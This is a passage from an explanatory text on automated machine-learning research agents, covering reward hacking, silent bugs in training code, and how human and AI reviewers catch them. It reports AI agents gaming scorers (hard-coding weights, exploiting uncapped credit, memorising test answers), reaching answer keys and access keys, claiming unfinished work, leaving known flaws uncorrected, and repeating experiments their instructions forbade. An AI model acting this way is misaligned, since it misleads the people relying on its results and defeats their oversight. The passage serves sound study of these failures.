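A simple model helps explain why a loophole may matter little at first and a great deal later. Write a candidate's score as $V = U + E$, where $U$ is its real usefulness and $E$ is credit for something else. If the two vary independently across candidates and follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that comes from $E$ is, on average,

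$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of $U$ and $E$.

If candidates differ as much in $U$ as in $E$, half of the winner's lead comes from $U$. The split was the same in the search over 200 settings, where luck took the place of $E$. As the agent runs out of real improvements, its new candidates differ less in $U$. Once they differ three times as much in $E$ as in $U$, 90% of the lead comes from $E$. Codex's runs on the Quran data followed this pattern, starting with a sound general method and producing memorised answers towards the end.

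A hidden test can reveal that a high score came from luck, because luck changes with new customers. But a model that gets credit for standing still or producing a black picture will do the same on a new test set and get credit again.

### Four incidents and a reversed score

Both kinds of exploitation appear in the account that Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, gives of a research system he built and operated alone. Its agents work for up to an hour on problems whose answers a program can check, and they see only a public score. In 104 recorded runs on 14 problems, Ganesan counted four incidents of gaming, usually within one round of the search:

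- *A tiny network for adding numbers.* Fewer parameters earned a higher score. An agent rewrote four of the network's weights as fixed constants in the code, which the scorer didn't count.
- *A quantum error-correcting code.* The scorer gave partial credit for near misses, so an unconfirmed larger code outscored a confirmed smaller one.
- *A search for planets.* The scorer accepted glitches in the brightness of stars as planets passing in front of them.
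- *The same search, with a corrected scorer.* Some types of event had no limit on the credit they earned, and an agent submitted 279 of them.

In the first and last incidents, the agent made a choice that a reader could have noticed. The quantum incident looks more like an ordinary search with a bad formula, since any program that maximised the partial credit could have reached the same outcome.

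In two of the four incidents, the agents described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. The agents working on the tiny network listed the constants as a risk for reviewers, and the planet-hunting agent wrote in its notebook that the extra credit lay in the events without a limit. Ganesan concludes that reading the notebooks is a low-effort way to detect gaming. But it would have missed the other two incidents, and the notes come too late for a review before the run.

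Of the 104 runs, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but eight of those owed some or all of the gain to exploiting a scorer that Ganesan later corrected. These are one person's figures for his own system. He didn't search the logs systematically for attempts to read hidden data, so he can't say how often they occurred.

Another fault concerned the direction of the score. In an automated run, one agent chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. The task was to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of 31 numbers, with as few comparisons as possible. The record was 180. The agent entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order:

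| Comparisons in the network | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The system had several safeguards against bad evaluators. It ran the evaluator on examples with known answers, a second agent tried to get invalid solutions accepted, and a third agent checked the final result with its own program. The evaluator rejected all 23 invalid solutions. The second agent read the scoring range as its author had intended and reported that the record scored 0.55, although the code gave it 0.45. None of the checks compared a better network with a worse one.

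No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no damage. If one had, the system would have treated the new record as a worse result and left it out of the final report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in an earlier chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent started work.

### Reading the evaluator and its surroundings

A reviewer with limited time should read the evaluator first and, if possible, run it. It is enough to start with a good solution, a worse one and one that does nothing. Comparing the first two would have exposed the reversed score, and the third would have shown that the cancellation script gives 92% to a network that ignores the customer data. These checks require no training, so they take minutes even if the full search takes days.

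The reviewer next needs to establish what the program can reach. In the cases above, agents or their programs obtained correct answers from a failure report, a finished model from the internet, access keys, another agent's work and an answer from the grader's memory. These might not appear in the training script until the agent decides to use them, so the reviewer also has to check the folder, the permissions and the network connection. Making the evaluator read-only is not enough. In the Quran study, the agents couldn't change the evaluator, but Codex still memorised the answers.

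A reviewer can get both of these right and still approve a search that exploits a loophole. Suppose the company notices the problem with accuracy and changes the score. Its staff can phone 50 customers to persuade them to stay, so the new evaluator takes the 50 customers a network ranks as most likely to leave and counts how many cancelled. The code is correct, the measure fits the purpose, and the program can't access anything it shouldn't.

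Suppose 50 of the 80 customers who cancelled had moved to a place the company doesn't serve, and had reported their new address beforehand. A network that puts them at the top of its list scores 50 out of 50. A network that looks for complaints scores 30 out of 50, all of them customers whom a phone call might have kept. The search saves the first network, and the staff spend their time phoning people who can't stay. If only five customers had moved, the staff would waste at most five of the 50 calls on them.

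The reviewer could have asked about customers who move, just as Sims could have asked about creatures that fall over. But the reviewer could rule out every such loophole only by knowing which of the 10,000 networks in the agent's search will score highest and what it will have learned, and nobody can know that without running the search.

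## Errors that run without crashing, and who finds them

Some defects in a generated optimiser are easier for a reviewer to find than a hidden loophole, because the whole mistake is in the code. If the cancellation script tries to read a column that doesn't exist, Python stops with an error message, and the agent usually fixes the line within minutes. But a script that measures accuracy on the wrong rows runs to the end and prints a number, so nothing prompts the agent to look again. A mistake that lets a program finish normally but report a wrong or misleading result is called a silent error.

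### Mistakes that let training finish

The textbook example is scaling the data before splitting it. Suppose the cancellation script standardises its columns with scikit-learn, a popular Python library:

```python
X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)      # all 9,000 customers
X_train, X_val, y_train, y_val = train_test_split(
    X, y, test_size=1000)
```

Here `fit_transform` takes each column's mean and spread from all 9,000 rows, including the 1,000 that later become the validation set. This is data leakage: information from the validation or test data reaches training, so the score can come out too high. The correct version splits first and takes the means from the training rows only:

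```python
X_train, X_val, y_train, y_val = train_test_split(
    X, y, test_size=1000)
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(X_train)     # 8,000 customers
X_train = scaler.transform(X_train)
X_val = scaler.transform(X_val)
```

With this much data, the leak has almost no effect on accuracy, because adding 1,000 random rows to 8,000 typically moves a column's mean by only about 0.4% of its standard deviation.

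The order of the lines matters much more if the preparation step uses the answers. Suppose the script replaces each customer's postcode with the share of customers there who cancelled, again computed on all 9,000 rows. For a postcode with one customer, the new column is that customer's answer. For a postcode with two, a value of 0 means neither cancelled and 1 means both did. The network learns to rely on this column and does very well on the validation rows, but a new customer's value can only be computed from the neighbours' answers.

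A script can also average a score incorrectly. Suppose the company wants to know what share of a network's alarms are right, and the script goes through the validation customers in two batches. In the first batch 9 of 10 alarms are right, and in the second 27 of 90. The average of the two percentages is 60%, but only 36 of the 100 alarms are right. The average also depends on how the script groups the customers, so a search that varies the batch size may raise the score just by regrouping them.

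If a script has `X_train` where `X_val` belongs, it evaluates each network on the training rows. The search then favours memorisation and will tend to choose a large network with a weak penalty. On a machine with eight GPUs, a script that sends the network only to `cuda:0`, the first GPU, leaves the other seven idle. The score is correct for the trained network, but under a fixed time limit that network has had far less training than the company paid for.

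| Mistake | Trace in the code | Sign during the run | Does the hidden test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling before splitting | `fit` above the line that splits | None | Hardly, since the effect is small |
| Cancellation rates from all rows | A calculation on `y` above the same line | Very high accuracy | Yes |
| Averaging percentages | A mean of batch scores | None | Only if separate code computes the test score |
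| Evaluating on training rows | `X_train` in the evaluator | Very high accuracy | Yes |
| One GPU of eight | A fixed device name | Seven idle GPUs | No |

A careful reader can find all five errors before the run, but the hidden test can expose a mistake only after the search has trained 200 networks and probably saved the wrong one.

Other leaks depend on what a row in the file represents. `train_test_split` assigns rows at random, which is fine if the file has one row per customer. If it has one row per customer per month, most customers appear in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well by recognising them. The code is identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to look at the file or ask someone who knows it.

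### Leakage checkers

Researchers automated part of this reading before agents wrote much training code. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a static analysis, which examines code without running it. It follows data from one call to the next and flags common forms of leakage, such as scaling the data before splitting it. They ran it on more than 100,000 public notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, and found that leakage was pervasive. Language models learn from public code, so they have presumably seen this mistake many times.

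*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google agent for Kaggle-style tasks that uses a language model to check its code for data leakage. Before a script runs, the agent extracts the lines that prepare the data. The model then checks whether they use validation or test rows improperly, and rewrites them if they do. Removing the checker raised the validation score on a Kaggle task but lowered the test score. A result from one task can't show how many leaks the checker misses.

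The direction of that result matters for the outer loop, though, because an agent that keeps whichever version has the best validation score will tend to keep one that leaks. If each of 50 versions of the cancellation script had an independent 5% chance of containing a serious leak, 92% of searches would produce at least one version with such a leak, and the agent would probably keep it. The script that reaches the reviewer is therefore more likely to contain a leak than a typical script from the same agent.

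### When the description doesn't match the code

Recent tests of research agents suggest that reading the agent's summary instead of the script is a bad idea with most models, even for a reviewer short of time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 research papers along with the code for the experiments. In 90 of the 135 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't.

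*Beyond fabrication* (2026) breaks such failures down by type and by model. Checks of whether a paper agreed with its code failed 52% of the time, while checks for hard-coded values failed 1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra failed none of the agreement checks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16%, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the other six agents failed between 56% and 84%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found a similar spread with earlier models. Two of the researchers inspected each of 117 agent-written papers and compared the reported results with the files. The results didn't match in 5% of papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code.

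A mismatch between the code and its description isn't necessarily a silent error, since the code may be right and the description wrong. But a statement in a summary like "we standardise using the training rows only" is weak evidence of what the script does, at least from an agent with a record like Kimi Code's. The newest models may have largely solved this problem, though a perfect result on one benchmark isn't enough to show that.

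### What human reviewers find

There is apparently no published figure for how many silent errors people find when they read machine-learning code. One of the closest experiments is in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which recruited eight people to look for errors in an agent-written research paper. Four got only the code and a final report containing errors the researchers had deliberately added, and they could search the code for keywords but not use AI tools. The other four also had an audit agent to help them. With groups of four, one unusually careful reader can change the result, so the experiment can't give a reliable detection rate. The added errors were also in the report, and people could use the code to expose them, whereas someone reviewing code before a run has to find errors in the code itself.

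*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a larger trial with reviewers of ordinary research papers. The 522 reviewers found on average 2.6 of nine major errors, or 29%, and short training courses helped only modestly. If reviewers of training code did equally well and their chances of noticing an error were independent, two reviewers would together find about half of the errors and three would find 64%. Code may be easier to review than a paper in some ways, because the procedure is exact, but it isn't safe to assume that a single reading catches most mistakes.

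People may also not open the code at all. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About three-quarters of the papers came with source code, typically 18 files. In 28 comments the scientists praised AI reviewers for inspecting the code, which in several cases had revealed bugs or data leakage that the text of the paper did not show. One scientist was impressed and said they don't regularly inspect code themselves because it would take a substantial amount of time. That is one person's remark, but the reason is plausible. At ten minutes each, reading all 50 versions of the cancellation script would take more than eight hours.

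In software teams, where reading code is the reviewer's job, people seem to spend more effort on AI-written code than on human-written code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an AI agent had written the code than when a person had. This is some evidence against the worry that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. But a longer conversation can also mean the code was harder to understand, and the count doesn't show whether the reviewers found more errors. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code.

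He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers whose output doubled. The share of their changes that was merged (accepted into the shared code) stayed flat, as did the share later reverted (undone). The revert rate should have risen if the extra code had often caused crashes or other visible faults, so the result is reassuring about those. But a flat rate on twice the output still means twice as many reverts for someone to deal with.

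Revert rates are much weaker evidence of silent errors, because people revert a change after they notice harm and trace it to that change. If an agent's edit to the cancellation script introduces a leak, the reported accuracy goes up, and the team has reason to keep the edit. The harm appears months later as phone calls to the wrong customers, and the staff may blame the market or the season. The flat merge rate is ambiguous too. Reviewers who accept the same share of twice as many changes may be seeing equally good code, or they may be giving each change less thought.

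### Errors that students missed

A study of student projects gives a better idea of which silent errors people overlook. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, collected 72 data analyses from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. About five fellow students had reviewed each project with access to its source code, and the instructor had checked their reviews and added comments. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same projects, and it could read and run the code.

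The model reported a series of mistakes that had let the code run normally while it computed the wrong thing:

- A model of an epidemic counted recoveries where it should have counted new infections.
- A program tested its fit on simulated data when it should have used the real data.
- A script read a time series in reverse order.
- An analysis of share prices assumed 365 trading days in a year, although there are about 252.

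The human reviewers had raised none of these. They were better at noticing that a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence, that a model ignored an obvious feature of the data, or that a figure was misleading. The model raised only about a third of the issues the people had raised. Lee and colleagues verified only some of the model's findings, so the study doesn't show how many of the model's objections were wrong.

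They also gave the model a checklist from the course. The model then found more gaps in the statistical method but focused less on bugs in the code, and its overlap with the human reviews hardly changed. A checklist for training code could have the same side effect. A reviewer who works through a list of known leaks may find those leaks and overlook an odd line that the list doesn't mention.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

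OpenAI has a language model review every pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall, the share of real errors the reviewer finds, to get fewer false alarms. Developers stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them with spurious problems. The team wants the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

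$$p\,S - H - (1-p)\,F > 0$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost it saves if it is, $H$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the damage done by a false alarm. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{H + F}{S + F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty minutes through distraction and lost trust. If the bug would waste half an hour, the comment is worth making only if it is at least 60% likely to be right. If the bug would ruin a ten-hour training run, 5% is enough. A reviewer for training scripts should therefore report much weaker suspicions than a reviewer for ordinary software should. Teams can adjust this threshold in OpenAI's tool with written instructions.

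Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. In the cancellation script, the changed lines might include a call to a data-loading function but not show whether that function has already scaled the data.

Authors changed their code after 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of those on pull requests written by OpenAI's own agent. A change suggests that the comment was useful, but doesn't prove there was a bug. In open-source projects, however, Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people.

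None of these figures measures the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall only on problems that people had confirmed after an earlier reviewer flagged them, so their measure leaves out errors that everyone overlooked. They warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The team watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks and has seen none so far.

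### A test with planted defects

Measuring what a reviewer misses requires knowing where the errors are. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) planted 65 defects in a toolkit for analysing X-ray observations and mixed them with 69 correct changes. Automatic checks first ran each change's tests twice and scanned its text for phrases that often accompany invented data. A language model then reviewed the changes that passed. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer.

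| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as an unexplained constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
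| Defects designed to pass the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The 15 wrong results that the automatic tests missed are the most similar to silent errors in a training script. They include a flipped sign, a confusion of degrees with radians, and histogram bins shifted by half their width. The reviewing model found all 15 by reading the code. Another language model compared the reviewer's reasons with the planted defects and judged that 44 of the reviewer's 46 correct rejections named the right problem.

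The same reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. Zhou tried eight models from five providers. They caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and raised the most false alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in the test, because real changes are defective less often. If one change in ten had a defect, a reviewer with GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates would reject about 98 defective changes and 522 sound ones out of every 1,000, so only 16% of its rejections would concern a real defect. In Zhou's pipeline an agent rewrites the rejected code, so false alarms add expense more than they frustrate people. Most of the objections to sound changes also identified real weaknesses, usually in the tests. But when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same tool ten times, three attempts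 ended without the reviewer's approval after five submissions.

The toolkit also had silent errors that nobody planted, in a helper function written by a person. An indexing mistake made the function leave out one of the telescope's three detector units. It also added independent uncertainties directly instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so it would have combined 3 and 4 to give 7 instead of 5. The function was in the trusted part of the code, which is assumed to be correct in the new-tool checks, and a human user eventually reported the problem. A reviewer of the cancellation script could make the same assumption about a data-cleaning module that the company has used for years.

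### Errors that agents made by themselves

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, because the person who plants an error has to think of it first. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used errors that agents had made while trying to write correct code. They took 90 patches (small code changes) to Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at several effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could run code and write their own tests.

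| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

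Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The true figure may be lower, because the stricter tests sometimes demand more than the task did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that checked the requirements concluded that the original request didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong.

Opus at high effort caught 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones, while Zhou's strictest reviewer caught 98% and rejected 58%. Part of this gap probably reflects the trade-off OpenAI describes. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a patch only for a missed requirement or a functional defect that matters, while Zhou's reviewer could also reject code for having weak tests. Where the errors come from probably matters too. Agent-written training scripts contain natural errors that remained after at least one run, so the Django result seems the better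 guide to them, though neither study includes any training code.

A reviewer may be less careful when it already knows the official fix. Opus had memorised many of the official Django fixes. When its reasoning drew on a memorised fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Shen and colleagues point out that the difference could also arise if the patches in the first group were harder.

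A second model adds less to a review than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about six times as often as two human reviewers did. If two models tend to miss the same errors, their agreement that a script is sound is little stronger as evidence than one model's opinion.

An agent may also find an error and not correct it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs in which agents worked on research tasks and reviewed their own results. In 660 of them, or 82.5%, the agent noticed a flaw in its work and left it uncorrected. The rate ranged from 60% to 92% across the eight models tested. A reviewer should therefore read the agent's notes for admitted problems and check whether the final script still has them.

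### Reading compared with running

An AI reviewer may be able to read only the written report, read the code as well, or also run the code on the data. Zhang and colleagues compared reviewers who saw only the paper with reviewers who could also inspect the code and logs. The second group's average scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower on a ten-point scale. The two groups used different reviewing systems, so the extra material may not account for the whole difference.

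The largest study of this question is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), which Maier (2026) describes in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies, most of which trained or examined small language models. This work was much closer to a generated optimiser than the Django patches were. Late in the study, one laboratory's agents founded a journal whose AI referees saw only the text of each paper. The referees noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. They couldn't tell whether a paper had disclosed its weakness or concealed it.

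When the referees were out of action for a while, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious gap between code and claim in each:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

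The editor found all three by reading. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found that answers from the benchmark had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Reading can reveal a leak like this, but somebody has to run the corrected program to measure its effect.

Running code is also a good way to test a reviewer's objections. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Major criticisms were therefore more likely to overturn the conclusion, but nearly a quarter of the criticisms that did so had been called minor.

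Times Higher Education quotes the preprint's finding that "executing code and data caught flaws missed by text-only AI review". The comparison is with reviewers who read the manuscript, so it shows little about how much running the code helps someone who has already read it. Running the cancellation script as written wouldn't expose a leak, because it would finish and report a high score. The reader first has to suspect the postcode column, and can then run the script without it to see how much of the accuracy came from that column.

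Rerunning experiments can also raise false alarms. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that researchers at SAI Labs had agents rerun experiments from papers chosen for talks at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. A failed reproduction may mean that the paper contains a silent error the conference's reviewers missed. It may also mean that the agents lacked the right data or computing power, or made a mistake, and the failure alone doesn't show which of these happened.

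The main reason to read the code before rerunning the experiment is cost. The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each, while repeating an experiment costs as much as the original training. But a reviewer who suspects the postcode column can train just two networks, one with the column and one without it, using about a hundredth of the computing needed for the full search. If accuracy drops from 95% to 80% without the column, the reviewer can leave the other 198 networks until the agent has fixed the script.

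## Checks before the run and limits during it

Rerunning a small part of a search can confirm a suspected fault, but a team that launches generated optimisers every day also needs protection against faults that nobody has thought of. It can check each script before launch and impose run limits, which are restrictions enforced from outside the program, such as a time budget or a read-only evaluator.

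### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Amazon used Karpathy's autoresearch method for twelve weeks in its book recommendation pipeline. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments on two systems that separate teams developed.

System A represents each book as a list of 128 numbers and is trained to put books close together if the same customers buy them. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to one they have already bought. The agent rewrites the whole training script every time, and a training run takes 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. System B sorts books into clusters and sub-clusters. Its agent changes only the settings and the design of the network, and a run takes 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. An iteration (one version of the program and its training run) costs about 760 times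 as much in System A as in System B.

Chandran and colleagues sorted the problems into five types. They count them in different units, so the figures can't be added up.

| Problem | System A (60+ iterations in 6 series) | System B (150+ iterations in 15 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults, such as crashes, timeouts and idle GPUs | 18% of iterations | 37% of iterations in the worst series |
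| Retesting ideas that had already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Minor variations on an exhausted idea | 5 or more iterations | 5 or more iterations |
| Choosing experiments without regard to cost | No count | 10 iterations wasted |
| Pursuing the score at the expense of its purpose | Does not apply, as there was one target | All three targets met in 0 of 15 series |

The 37% comes from a series of 30 iterations in which 11 in a row failed before a person stepped in. All 11 failed because System B's evaluator had a 600-second limit and couldn't process a batch ten times the usual size in that time. In System A, a mistake in the code that spreads work across GPUs sent 70 million pieces of text to a single GPU for over ten hours.

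### The Code Fixer

The team added the Code Fixer because of that fault. It is a language model that reads each System A script before launch and rewrites it to remove bugs. It runs on Claude Opus 4.6, while the agent that writes the scripts runs on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In an earlier design, a reviewing model described the bugs and left the writing agent to fix them. The reviewer returned unreadable output on 14 consecutive calls, and the writing agent put the same prohibited file operation back into its script six times in four iterations, before any training had finished. Letting the reviewer edit the script directly removed the need for that exchange.

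On its first pass over a script, the Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs:

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Memory use that could crash a GPU | 4 |
| Work not spread properly across GPUs | 3 |
| Unnecessary or repeated computation | 3 |
| Data not divided properly among GPUs | 2 |
| Mistakes in the evaluation loop or in combining scores | 2 |

One of the bugs in the second row would have made an 8-GPU job run on a single GPU for more than ten hours. Most of the other bugs would also have wasted time or memory. The two evaluation mistakes are more like the silent errors that people and models often miss in review.

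Chandran and colleagues count the bugs that the Code Fixer corrected, but not those it missed or introduced. The 14 corrections show that a check before launch can be worthwhile, but they don't show what share of bugs it catches. If a person approves the agent's script before the Code Fixer rewrites it, the program that runs is not the one they approved.

### What the instructions didn't prevent

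The instructions for System B stated that training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) caused overfitting and told the agent not to test it again. The agent tested it at least six times across several series, each time reasoning that circumstances had changed. A launcher that blocked any run above a set number of epochs would have prevented these tests. Such a limit is cruder than an instruction because it also blocks the agent when circumstances really have changed.

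A rule about epochs would not have helped with System B's score, weighted coherence:

$$C = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

$L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ measure how similar the books within a cluster are at the top three levels of the hierarchy. The agent found it could raise $C$ by allowing more clusters, since smaller clusters contain more similar books. The result was useless to customers browsing the shop, because many clusters at the deeper levels held only one book.

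The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. It then had three targets (coherence, genre purity and typical cluster size), and no series met all three. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflicted and that more tuning wouldn't help, so a person designed a separate processing step to handle the problem outside the model.

The agent also made a useful change that nobody had asked for. System A's purchase data covered only about 17% of the catalogue, so the other books had no representation. During an experiment on something else, the agent added a way to represent these books from their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. The Code Fixer found a multi-GPU bug in the new code before it ran. A reviewer who had read only the experiment's stated purpose would not have expected the program to start covering millions more books.

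### The best date and the average date

System A's best version reached a Recall@6 of 6.90%, 1.82 times the 3.79% that engineers had achieved in four weeks of manual work. The team then tested the same version on 11 different purchase dates, where it averaged 6.18%, or 1.63 times the manual result, with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

The record of the search gives 6.90%, the highest of the 11 results, so selection bias probably accounts for some of the difference. Most of the improvement is clearly real, since even the average is more than eight standard deviations above the manual result. Online trials were still under way when the paper appeared, so nobody yet knew whether customers would buy more books.

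### Prevent or revert

Chandran and colleagues propose a rule: "when iterations are expensive, prevent; when iterations are cheap, react." System A used the Code Fixer to prevent failures, while System B reacted to them by automatically reverting to the previous version. In one series, System B reverted in 4 of 21 iterations, after the agent had tried settings that needed too much memory.

The rule follows from comparing the time a check takes with the run time it saves, much as OpenAI's code reviewer applies a similar comparison to each comment. Suppose the check prevents one wasted run in ten. It then saves an average of 84 minutes per script with 14-hour runs, but only three minutes with 30-minute runs. A five-minute check would therefore save time in System A but lose time in System B.

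The evidence for the rule is thin, as Chandran and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from two systems at one company, and the team never tested the same system with and without each safeguard under equal conditions. System A's best score rose from 4.17% with the writing agent alone to 5.48% with the Code Fixer, and to 6.90% with a third agent that suggested new directions. But each later stage built on all the earlier experiments, so part of the improvement might have come without the added agents.

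Automatic revert only reacts to failures that cause a crash or lower the score. A data leak raises the score, so the loop keeps the change that introduced it. Catching this kind of error requires a check before the run or a fresh test afterwards, even if each run costs only a few cents.

### A short trial run

LinkedIn requires a trial run before full training. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTorch, an agent loop that writes new models and converts old ones to PyTorch, a machine-learning library. AutoTorch first runs its training code for 30 steps on one GPU, with 256 examples per step. The trial checks that the error falls, that the calculations stay finite and that the model doesn't give nearly the same output for every case. An engineer then reviews the code, and the agent starts full training on several GPUs only after approval.

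A successful trial proves that the program can start, read its data and complete those 30 steps, but not that later steps will work. For example, the trial might pass the check for constant outputs, but the full cancellation script might then train 199 ordinary networks and one that predicts that no customer will cancel, and choose that one. The company should therefore repeat the check on the chosen network.

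A trial should also run through evaluation and saving, even if it shortens the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a sample of 400 failed programs on a Microsoft platform and found that failures during evaluation made up 24% of the total but used 81% of the GPU time. Wen, Wang and colleagues cite these figures in *Plumbline* (2026) as a reason to check training before a long run. For the cancellation script, a trial could train two networks for one pass each, score them on the validation customers and save the better one. That takes 160 weight updates instead of 320,000.

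Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production for training language models, includes some short trials that have an exact right answer:

- Before loading a saved model, it fills every weight with "not a number", a special value. Any weight that the program forgets to load then stands out.
- It trains for one step with a learning rate of zero and exports the model. The weights must come out exactly as they went in.
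- It deliberately puts a fault into a copy of some inputs, and the check passes only if it finds the fault.

These checks are much stronger evidence than a falling error, because even a program with a serious bug may be learning something. Plumbline found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. Its developers also run longer tests, because some faults appear only with the full model or after many steps, when memory fills up or small differences between GPUs have accumulated. *TTrace* (2025) describes a silently buggy program whose error curve stayed close to the correct one for many steps.

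### Extrapolating from small runs

A small run can often predict how long the full run will take. If the largest network in the cancellation search takes 0.4 seconds for 80 steps, it needs 8 seconds for 1,600, and 200 networks should take no more than about 27 minutes. The same calculation might have saved Amazon eleven iterations. If System B's evaluator needed more than a minute for a normal batch, a batch ten times as large was likely to exceed the ten-minute limit. These forecasts fail if the time grows faster than the amount of data, or if the larger job no longer fits in memory.

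Forecasting which setting will win is harder. Take the simple error curve $x^2/2$, and suppose each batch gives a slope with a random error whose variance is 1. The expected squared distance from the best value, $m_t$, then changes at each step as follows:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\eta)^2\, m_t + \eta^2$$

The first term is progress towards the best value, and the second is the effect of the noise. A larger learning rate $\eta$ speeds up the progress but also adds more noise. Starting from a squared distance of 1, the results are:

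| Learning rate | After 80 steps (one pass) | After 1,600 steps (20 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.204 | 0.005 |

After one pass, the higher rate looks about four times better, but after 20 passes the lower rate is ten times better. A team that tried all 200 settings for one pass and kept only those with the best early results could therefore discard the best setting.

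Of LinkedIn's 115 AutoTorch runs, 92 completed full training, and 77 of those produced a model that met the quality requirements. The other 15 did not, even though they had passed the small-scale checks and an engineer's review. Some may have missed only the requirement that a converted model score above 90 out of 100 for similarity to the original, since engineers could let a lower-scoring conversion go ahead.

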